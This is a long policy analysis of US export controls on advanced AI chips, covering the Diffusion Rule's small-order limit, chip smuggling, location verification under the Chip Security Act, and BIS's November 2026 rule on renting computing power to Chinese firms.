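Many companies wanted looser rules. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked for "more flexibility on small purchases" and objected to "arbitrary computing power thresholds" in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, filed a critical comment in April. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also criticised the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).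 DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association in Brussels, told BIS that the United States and the EU could win the "tech race" only together.

Some groups that shared Anthropic's concern about smuggling were wary of burdening small buyers. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, endorsed the rule's security aims and called for better enforcement, but said any revision should keep "easy diffusion of chips at low quantities". *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, warned that overly broad or complex rules could stifle legitimate trade and recommended technology that verifies where chips are.

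The companies in this debate all had money at stake. Anthropic needs a lot of computing power, and it told BIS that a supply shortage was holding back American AI labs. It also argued that the near-term supply of chips and electrical equipment would be too small to build AI infrastructure both in the United States and overseas. Limits on foreign purchases could therefore leave more chips for American developers, including Anthropic, and slow foreign competitors. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it would not lose any sales if the threshold were lowered.

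BIS can delay or refuse any Nvidia chip sale that needs a licence. McKay notes that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in January 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks has accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against an earlier chip export bill of his.

Cloud companies had reasons both to oppose and to support tighter limits. Oracle was planning large data centres in Malaysia, and its executive vice-president predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would be among the most destructive ever for the American technology industry (Glueck, 2025). But a lower small-order limit could bring business to the largest American cloud companies, since a foreign firm that cannot easily buy 1,000 chips may rent them instead.

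These interests do not fully predict who took which side. OpenAI needs chips for the same reasons as Anthropic, but it criticised the rule that Anthropic defended.

### What each limit would allow

The table compares the existing limit with the reported figure of 500, Burga's figure of 200 and an illustrative figure of 100. The values assume a price of about $23,500 per H100, based on Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700. The B300 column uses the performance of the chips in Nvidia's eight-chip server, and the Rubin column uses preliminary figures.

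| Limit in H100s | TPP per year | Approximate value in H100s | B200s | B300s | Rubin chips | Buyers needed to import 16,000 H100s in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 26.9 million | $40 million | 747 | 498 | 192 | 10 |
| 500 | 7.9 million | $12 million | 219 | 146 | 56 | 32 |
| 200 | 3.2 million | $5 million | 88 | 59 | 22 | 80 |
| 100 | 1.6 million | $2.4 million | 43 | 29 | 11 | 160 |

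A cluster of 16,000 H100s would be useful to a serious AI developer. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months, running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its rated speed.

The numbers of buyers in the last column are for a smuggler who has to buy all the chips within one calendar year. Because the allowance renewed every January, a smuggler could have bought half the chips in December and the rest a few weeks later, using only 5, 16, 40 or 80 companies.

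Companies often buy current chips in whole racks, and a low limit might not cover even one. Anthropic's comment lists Nvidia's GB200 at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 40,000 TPP per chip, so a rack of 72 has 2.88 million TPP. The existing limit would have covered nine racks a year. A limit of 500 H100s would have covered two, and a limit of 200 would have covered one. A limit of 100 would not have covered a full rack, so a buyer would have needed a licence to buy one.

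These numbers would be even smaller for Rubin chips. A rack of 72 would have about 10 million TPP, so even the reported limit of 500 H100s would not cover one rack. To keep exempting a fixed amount of hardware, BIS would have to raise the TPP limit with each generation of chips.

### The case for a lower limit

BIS set the original limit with frontier training in mind, and 1,700 H100s were already too few to train a frontier model. Lowering the limit is therefore justified only if it prevents smuggling.

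The clearest benefit of a lower threshold is that officials would see more purchases before the chips leave. Under the exception, sellers did not have to wait for BIS's approval. In a licence review, officials can ask who owns the buyer and whether it has a building with enough electricity to run the chips, then refuse the sale or attach conditions. A new company in Malaysia that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought them all under the existing exception, but with a limit of 500 it would have needed a licence for the other half.

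A lower limit would also require a smuggler to run more front companies, but Burga notes that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the 160 companies in the last row of the table would cost $800,000, while 16,000 H100s are worth about $376 million. Registration fees would therefore not deter smugglers at any of these limits.

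Finding credible buyers is harder, and each extra one adds to the risk of exposure. If each front company had a 5% chance of being discovered, independent of the others, there would be a 60% chance that none in a network of 10 was discovered. That chance would fall to 19% with 32 companies and to about 0.03% with 160.

That calculation favours a lower limit because it assumes that discovering one front company exposes the whole network. If investigators seize one company's chips and never find the others, the smuggler loses only that company's share, and the expected loss is 5% of the chips whatever the limit. The benefit of a lower limit depends on investigators following shared addresses, bank accounts or freight forwarders from one company to the next. This takes staff, which is another reason Anthropic's request for enforcement money matters.

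A lower limit would also reduce the number of chips that could enter a country outside its cap. At the existing limit, 30 buyers could exceed the default three-year cap in a single year. It would take 100 buyers at a limit of 500 and 499 at a limit of 100.

The known cases suggest that a lower limit would have directly affected few smuggled chips. If a single Tier 2 buyer had placed each order, a limit of 500 would have covered the ALX Solutions case, and a limit of 100 would also have covered the Janford Realtor case. Together, the two cases account for less than 1% of known smuggled chips, though the share could be much higher among undetected cases.

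### The case against

The most immediate harm would be to universities and small companies that had to wait for a licence. Delay would be the main problem for most of them, because officials would presume approval. A limit of 500 would still let a buyer import about $12 million worth of H100s a year without a licence, which is more than most universities spend on chips.

Some buyers could be refused, however, because their chips would count against the country cap. Suppose 50 companies in one country each wanted 1,000 H100s. At the existing limit, none would count. At a limit of 500, each company would need a licence for 500 chips, and together they would use 25,000, about half of the country's three-year allowance. BIS could avoid this by raising the cap at the same time or reserving part of it for small buyers, but neither Anthropic nor Burga proposed doing so.

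BIS might also be unable to handle the extra applications, and reviewing those from universities would leave officials less time for companies already under suspicion. The administration had decided to cut BIS's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily. CSIS doubted that BIS could enforce even the existing limit, because it relied on buyers to report their own totals. CNAS advised the administration to match any revision to what BIS could implement and enforce.

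More funding would address this objection, as Anthropic recognised, but Congress controls the budget. BIS could lower the limit in a few weeks and then wait years for the staff it needed. Burga's proposal would reduce the work by applying the lower limit only in listed countries and by exempting certified chips. Nobody has published the number of purchases between 500 and 1,700 H100s, so the length of the queue is unknown. The End-User Review Committee would have needed that number before choosing a limit.

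Opponents also feared that buyers would turn to China. Freifeld reports that seven Republican senators argued in an April 2025 letter that the rule would push Tier 2 countries towards China's "unregulated cheap substitutes". The letter was about the whole rule, but a lower limit would extend licensing to customers who had so far been exempt.

Anthropic's comment contains a partial answer. According to its figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had reportedly judged that Chinese hardware and software were years from being a viable alternative. Rewriting software for Huawei's chips just to avoid a licence application would be a lot of work for a university with a few engineers. But those figures date from spring 2025, and the argument weakens as Chinese chips improve. It also depends on licences arriving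 reasonably quickly. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants the United States to track exported chips, agrees that broad restrictions increase demand for Chinese alternatives.

The hardest objection to answer is that a lower limit would do little against large schemes that rely on false paperwork. The biggest known buyers were already buying far more than 1,700 H100s, and a buyer willing to falsify a certificate could falsify a licence application too. CSIS notes that a company with no allowance left could buy through another company that still had some. The seller generally would not know whether its customer had passed the chips on. CSIS also lists small orders and licensed sales under the country cap as remaining loopholes.

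Supporters can reply that a licence application gives officials a chance to catch a smuggler's lie before the chips are shipped. How much this helps depends on how carefully officials check. If BIS approved most applications based on the documents alone, a lower limit would create more work for honest buyers without making smuggling much harder.

### Other ways to close the gap

BIS could have kept the limit at 1,700 and counted small orders against the country cap. That would have closed the gap in the cap, which a lower limit only narrows. But BIS would have needed a current total for every country, and CSIS questioned whether it could keep one even for licensed sales. A hospital that wanted a single server could also have found that larger companies had used up its country's cap. Alternatively, BIS could have recorded small orders without blocking any, by requiring sellers to report the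 number of chips with each certificate. If a country's purchases suddenly multiplied, BIS would know which country to investigate.

Another option is to combine the purchases of companies under common ownership. The Diffusion Rule already did this for corporate groups, and BIS could have made clear that it also applied to companies owned by the same individual. This would place almost no burden on honest buyers. It would catch a careless smuggler who registered ten companies in his own name, but not one who paid ten other people to act as owners.

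Stronger buyer checks would address false paperwork more directly. CSIS asked whether exporters had any duty beyond collecting the buyer's certificate. BIS could have required sellers to confirm, before shipping, that a buyer had a suitable data centre and enough money of its own to pay for the chips. BIS would need fewer new staff because sellers would do the checking, but sellers have a financial interest in approving buyers. A check before shipment also cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

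Location verification continues after the sale and could use the timed signals that BIS suggested for national validated end users. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

Burga says the method is accurate to within tens to hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but may not be enough for Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A smuggler can also disconnect the chips, although BIS would be alerted when they stopped responding. To make a chip in China appear to be elsewhere, the smuggler would probably have to extract its secret cryptographic key and forge precisely timed replies. Burga considers this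 very difficult to do for thousands of chips.

Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the bill and two related ones in early December (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

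Negotiators included all three in the text of the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

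The version that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose timed signals or periodic inspections. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed certifications by American companies that keep control of the chips.

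Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this criticism.

Nvidia has opposed mandatory mechanisms with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill's supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geographic lock. Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking on its own terms. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require foreign "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

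The choice of mechanism would matter most for small orders. Inspectors can visit one data centre with 16,000 chips more easily than 160 sites with 100 chips each, but a server can send timed signals to all 160 sites at little extra cost. If the Commerce Department relied on inspections, it would probably concentrate on large sites, and small buyers would receive the least scrutiny after the sale as well as before it.

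## The rules that replaced the tiers

Since 19 November 2026, whether a company needs a licence for advanced AI chips has depended on where it is, where its parent has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. The rules set no annual allowances for companies and no caps for countries. The United States adopted this arrangement eighteen months after giving up on the Diffusion Rule. In between, it relied on individual agreements and on older rules whose status was uncertain.

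### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Poland also made the last of these arguments. BIS had not fully worked out the new regime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

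The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, although BIS had promised not to enforce its tiers and caps. Some of its provisions had also put older BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those provisions still applied.

Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with the Gulf states individually. Under a preliminary agreement reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. If all were B300s, one year's imports would come to at least 27,000 million TPP, or 34 times the Diffusion Rule's default three-year cap.

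The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. That is between 1,890 and 2,100 million TPP per company, depending on the performance figure used for the chip. Even so, each approval was more than twice the default cap for a whole country and exceeded the 1,582.5 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a national validated end user at the time. On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that Commerce had eased export controls for the UAE.

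A draft reported in March 2026 would have scaled the requirements to the size of a purchase, keeping the small-order exception's basic idea of examining large buyers more closely than small ones. BIS never put the draft into force, and the licence requirements it introduced in November for particular countries do not depend on quantity.

### The guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

The uncertainty about the Diffusion Rule mattered most for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The 2023 headquarters test now appeared alongside the worldwide licence requirement that BIS was not enforcing, so a seller could argue that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a licence.

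BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. BIS (2026) explained that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce did not cover chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Genuine data-centre operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice".

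Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The length is doubtful, because only about 12 months had passed since BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to a Bloomberg report that Tech Times cites, Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap. If they were right, a company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence during those months broke the law.

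The guidance did less for countries such as Vietnam, where local buyers had needed licences since 2023 because of their location. The Diffusion Rule had replaced that requirement with a worldwide one. The promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement, read literally, meant that a Vietnamese-owned buyer in Vietnam no longer needed a licence.

### What the November 2026 rule repealed

BIS settled most of these questions with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule replaces the term "artificial intelligence", used in earlier rules, with "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order had changed the government's vocabulary.

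In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to present a rule in its own field. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also blamed Commerce for its handling of Megaspeed.

The repeal removed nearly every part of the tier system. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deletions:

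- the worldwide licence requirement;
- the list of Tier 1 countries and the exception for buyers there;
- the small-order exception, License Exception Low Processing Performance;
- the framework for approving data centres as validated end users; and
- the controls on model weights.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two provisions: the exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Without that scope, the new control on data centres would not cover chips shipped directly from Asian factories.

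### Licences for five more countries

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says it chose these five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one passage and an "unacceptable risk" in another. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

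BIS's list shares four of its five countries with one that Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress drew up in 2025 for his lower small-order limit. Burga named six countries outside groups D:1 and D:4 as possible hotspots for diversion. BIS left out two of them, India and the Philippines, and added Brazil. India's omission is notable because C4ADS, the non-profit that traced individual shipments, found restricted chips passing through India on their way to China.

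Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need a licence to receive chips in the five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore send any number of chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, and the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit no longer applies. Gayed reports that sellers must file monthly and that the first reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026.

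The exclusion does not cover companies from allied countries, so a Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips even if an American one there does not. Under the Diffusion Rule, both could have applied for universal approval and faced the same limits in Malaysia.

It may also make smuggling easier. Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling chips, ran a real company in Texas. Someone in his position could name an American company as the final user of servers in Singapore and resell them once they arrived. The reports would give BIS a record of the sale but would not stop the shipment.

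With the small-order exception repealed, a local company in one of the five countries no longer has an allowance it can use before it needs a licence. BIS's summary of the rule lists only one exclusion from the five-country requirement, which depends on where the buyer is headquartered, not on the size of the order. The older exceptions are unlikely to help, because Notified Advanced Computing covers consumer-grade and weaker data-centre chips, and the manufacturing exception does not cover delivery to a customer who will run the chips. A Malaysian hospital that wants a single server with eight H100s therefore appears to need a licence.

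How much this hurts the hospital depends on how officials review its application. If they presume approval, as they did from 2023 for most buyers in groups D:1 and D:4, the main harm will be delay.

BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. BIS could also temporarily ban exports to the foreign companies involved or add them to the Entity List.

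### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

The other main part of the rule concerns chips that stay outside China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

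BIS regulates the chips rather than declaring such rental an export. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Officials review applications case by case. Wiley believes this greatly narrows BIS's old position but leaves part of it intact.

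The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in Germany or Japan, and coverage depends on where their customers are based. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the control as covering data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

The threshold converts into chips as follows:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within 12 million TPP |
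|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 54,000 | 222 |
| B300, as announced | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin (preliminary figure) | 140,000 | 85 |

The new threshold is lower than the old small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP, but it counts the computing power that a data centre makes available to certain customers rather than the chips that a buyer imports in a year. It doesn't matter how many chips the data centre owns or when it bought them. A Polish operator with 20,000 H100s stays below the threshold if only 700 of them serve Chinese companies.

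If that operator rents out another 100 to Chinese customers, it reaches 12.7 million TPP. A supplier that knows this then needs a licence to ship further advanced chips to the data centre, including chips meant for Polish customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

If a data centre crosses the threshold after its chips have arrived, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must also investigate whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

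Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading customers across several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance work between them. A Chinese developer could still rent 757 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and have about 15,000. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could run copies of a finished model at every site. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder training models more than running them, although BIS wanted to restrict both.

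In 90 days, 757 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, under the same assumptions as for the small-order limit (16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the rated speed). They would need nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. So a Chinese company that stays under the threshold at one site cannot train a frontier model there in a reasonable time.

TPP measures computing speed, however, not how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays within the threshold and gets about 276,000 chip-days of computing. One that rents 5,000 H100s for a day gets only 5,000 chip-days but exceeds the threshold more than sixfold.

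The wording also leaves some doubt about whose use counts towards the threshold. BIS refers in places to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries and elsewhere to "an entity". Two Chinese companies using 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold if their use is added together, but not if each customer is counted separately. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them together. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and its aggregation method as important subjects for public comments.

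The control covers more hardware than the small-order exception did, because it includes the less powerful data-centre chips in category 3A090.b. Morrison Foerster also points out that the control has no *de minimis* level. US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value comes from controlled American parts. Under the new control, a company that knows about the prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption when it passes on a foreign-made server containing a controlled US chip.

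BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. But chips that rank videos can also train other AI models, so an operator relying on the exemption will need a way to know what its customer is running.

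### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Because these would affect the next delivery of chips, they give BIS some hold over operators that it could not easily inspect or fine. Johnson reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the text gives them to data centres. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions, for shipments already on their way.

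Whether earlier rentals were legal is in dispute. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legality. BIS describes the requirement already in force as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in the restricted countries, and the disagreement may be over what "for" means. If the requirement covers chips that such a company only rents, some operators and their suppliers may have needed licences before November. In Wiley's view, US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

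### Chips that foreign companies design themselves

A company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips could design its own and pay a factory in another country to make them. BIS already required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. BIS wanted to oversee companies from those countries when they use advanced factories elsewhere. The rule may make it harder for a Malaysian or Singaporean chip designer to get its chips made.

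### What a local company can import

The table compares the position of locally owned companies in five countries that the Diffusion Rule placed in Tier 2. It assumes the companies rent no significant computing power to Chinese customers. The entries for the UAE and Vietnam use each country's group when BIS extended its controls in 2023.

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
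|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1,699 H100s a year without a licence; more with a licence or advance approval | Licence for any number, as one of the five added countries |
| India | Same | Any number without a licence |
| Poland | Same | Any number without a licence |
| UAE | Same, if BIS had corrected a conflict in the text | Licence for any number under group D:4, unless the easing of July 2026 applies |
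| Vietnam | Same, if BIS had corrected a conflict in the text | Licence for any number under group D:1 |

BIS thus restricted exports to some countries more than Anthropic had asked and loosened the limits for others. In Malaysia, a local company can now buy no H100s without a licence, whereas Burga proposed a limit of 200. Poland and India have no limit, so a company there could buy 100,000 H100s, twice the old default cap for a whole country.

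This changes where a smuggler would set up a front company. A front company in Malaysia now has to pass a licence review even for its first server, while one in India can order 10,000 H100s without any review based on its location, as long as it hides its plan to send them to China. If smugglers move to India, BIS can add it to the list, but only after noticing the move.

### Reactions

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step". His statement in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) is mostly about remote access and does not mention the five countries.

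Gayed, writing in an investor newsletter that puts forward Nvidia as a stock idea, considers the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. He argues that BIS replaced an unworkable system of global rationing with rules that favour American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets. His description is fair for Microsoft or Oracle, but less so for a Singaporean cloud company, which could buy chips freely while BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule and now needs a licence for each purchase.

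Companies and governments can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. An interim final rule applies while the agency considers them, so local buyers in the five countries already need licences. The deadline for data centres with Chinese customers is 17 February, four weeks after the comment period ends.

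## The arguments for and against dividing the world into tiers

BIS abandoned the tiers two days before exporters had to comply with them, so nobody can measure the good or harm they would have done. But supporters and opponents predicted what would happen both with and without caps, and a year and a half without caps is long enough to check some of those predictions.

### Closing the route through uncontrolled countries

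The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its worldwide licence requirement partly by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations". If only exports to some countries need a licence, smugglers can set up in the others. A worldwide requirement removes that option and gives officials a record of where the chips are and who uses them.

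Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, raised the further problem of remote use in a podcast (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). He thought the rule helped with both smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, though he said there were other ways to tackle them.

The smuggling cases partly support this argument. Many of the large ones involve Singapore and Malaysia, where most buyers needed no licence, and C4ADS has traced chips through India. But the worldwide requirement had large exemptions. Tier 1 buyers needed only a certificate, and small buyers in Tier 2 needed little more. Alan Hao Hsu bought his chips inside the United States before smuggling them out. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also gives inconsistent implementation by allies as one reason to doubt that export controls work in the long run. A worldwide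 rule would have relied on more foreign governments than a narrow one.

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, the year the United States dropped the rule. This is poor evidence that the tiers would have prevented the increase, because the United States also tightened its direct controls on China that spring, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle.

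The case for a worldwide licence is also separate from the case for caps, because BIS could have required a licence everywhere and still approved any quantity for a buyer it trusted.

### Where companies build the largest clusters

Anthropic argued that caps would keep AI infrastructure in America. It compared data centres with the solar panel and lithium-ion battery industries, which Chinese companies now dominate. Anthropic wrote that both products were first developed and commercialised in the United States, although Japan's Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries. It also cited chip manufacturing, in which the US share of world production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Other governments were offering money and energy to attract data centres. Anthropic warned that without controls, the United States could become a net consumer of foreign computing power within three to five years.

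Data-centre forecasts and plans gave reasons to take this seriously in early 2025. CSIS cited forecasts that Malaysia's capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. India's richest man, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a 3,000-megawatt campus, and a Brazilian company had proposed one of 4,750 megawatts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so all the H100s in a default country cap would have drawn about 64 megawatts, less than 4% of the Malaysian capacity suited to advanced chips. Operators with BIS approval would have had to provide the rest.

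The largest clusters have stayed in the United States, though no export rule required companies to build them there. Epoch AI finds that the record for the world's most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. On that trend it should now be nearly 1.2 million. Since BIS dropped the caps, the record holders have included sites in Indiana, Georgia and Ohio, and the largest today, Colossus 2, is in Tennessee.

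This does not yet refute Anthropic's forecast, which runs to 2028 at the earliest. Large data centres take time to plan and build, so a year and a half is a short test. A list of record holders also leaves out smaller sites, which could be multiplying abroad.

The Gulf is the most likely exception. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, which gives each company between 119,000 and 133,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the current record. But the UAE's preliminary agreement allowed up to 500,000 chips a year. If they were all B300s, one year's imports would have more computing power than Colossus 2. Frontier-sized clusters would then move abroad because the US government had agreed to it, and American companies would own four-fifths of the chips.

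### Chips in exchange for security commitments

The United States and its partners control the supply of the best AI chips, so they can ask buyers for something in return for access. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) described the rule as an attempt to use computing power as strategic leverage. IAPS considers it the most promising way to steer the spread of AI towards America and its partners. Operators that wanted BIS approval had to give up certain Chinese suppliers, so they could not keep "a foot in both camps", as Heim said on a podcast.

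CSIS expected the effect to last because a country that relied on American cloud companies would have to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild its software before it could switch to Huawei. But it thought this would hold only while complying cost less than switching, other chips remained too weak to be a reasonable alternative, and China's industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. Otherwise, it warned, Tier 2 countries would become "reluctant vassals" looking for a way out.

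The Gulf deals show that Washington can use this leverage without tiers. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese holdings and Huawei equipment before the Diffusion Rule existed, and both G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting requirements after BIS had stopped enforcing it. The tiers would have extended such demands to countries that Washington had no particular reason to negotiate with. Since May 2025, a local company in Poland or India has been able to buy any number of chips without comparable commitments.

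### Published limits and private deals

Congress requires export control rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS published the country caps for 2025 to 2027 to make them predictable. Heim preferred this to the older practice, in which officials could attach conditions to a licence without outsiders knowing. Janet Egan of CNAS, also speaking to Frazier and colleagues, compared that practice with the screening of foreign investments, where companies seldom see how officials reach a decision. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could at least read the criteria.

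The published limits lasted four months. BIS had issued them a week before a new president took office, and CSIS thought it more likely than not that his administration would embrace and expand them. Instead, the administration promised not to enforce the rule, which had not been repealed. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies then had to decide how much legal risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the decision legally counted as a rule.

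Even if the caps had survived, they would have been more predictable for a country than for a company. An Indonesian company planning a data centre for 2027 could not have known whether earlier buyers would use up the country's cap. CSIS expected governments to decide which projects got the chips.

Bilateral deals were less predictable still, because a company hoping for terms like G42's had no published schedule to consult.

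### Would China fill the gap?

Opponents warned that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Seven Republican senators argued this in April 2025, and Heim called it the most prominent criticism he had heard. The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that early deployments last because they are expensive to replace. When Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, the change cost $650 million and was expected to take seven years. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and software will win. A country that built its first AI data centres with Huawei chips might therefore keep buying them even after Nvidia's became available.

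Heim replied in January 2025 that there was little sign of it. He had looked at about 250 AI models whose training hardware was known and found two that used Huawei's chips. A colleague had searched for Chinese AI chips in data centres around the world and found few. Heim recommended checking again regularly.

Epoch AI has since estimated how much Huawei can produce:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
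| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of a current chip, in petaFLOPS | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies do not yet make in large quantities. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

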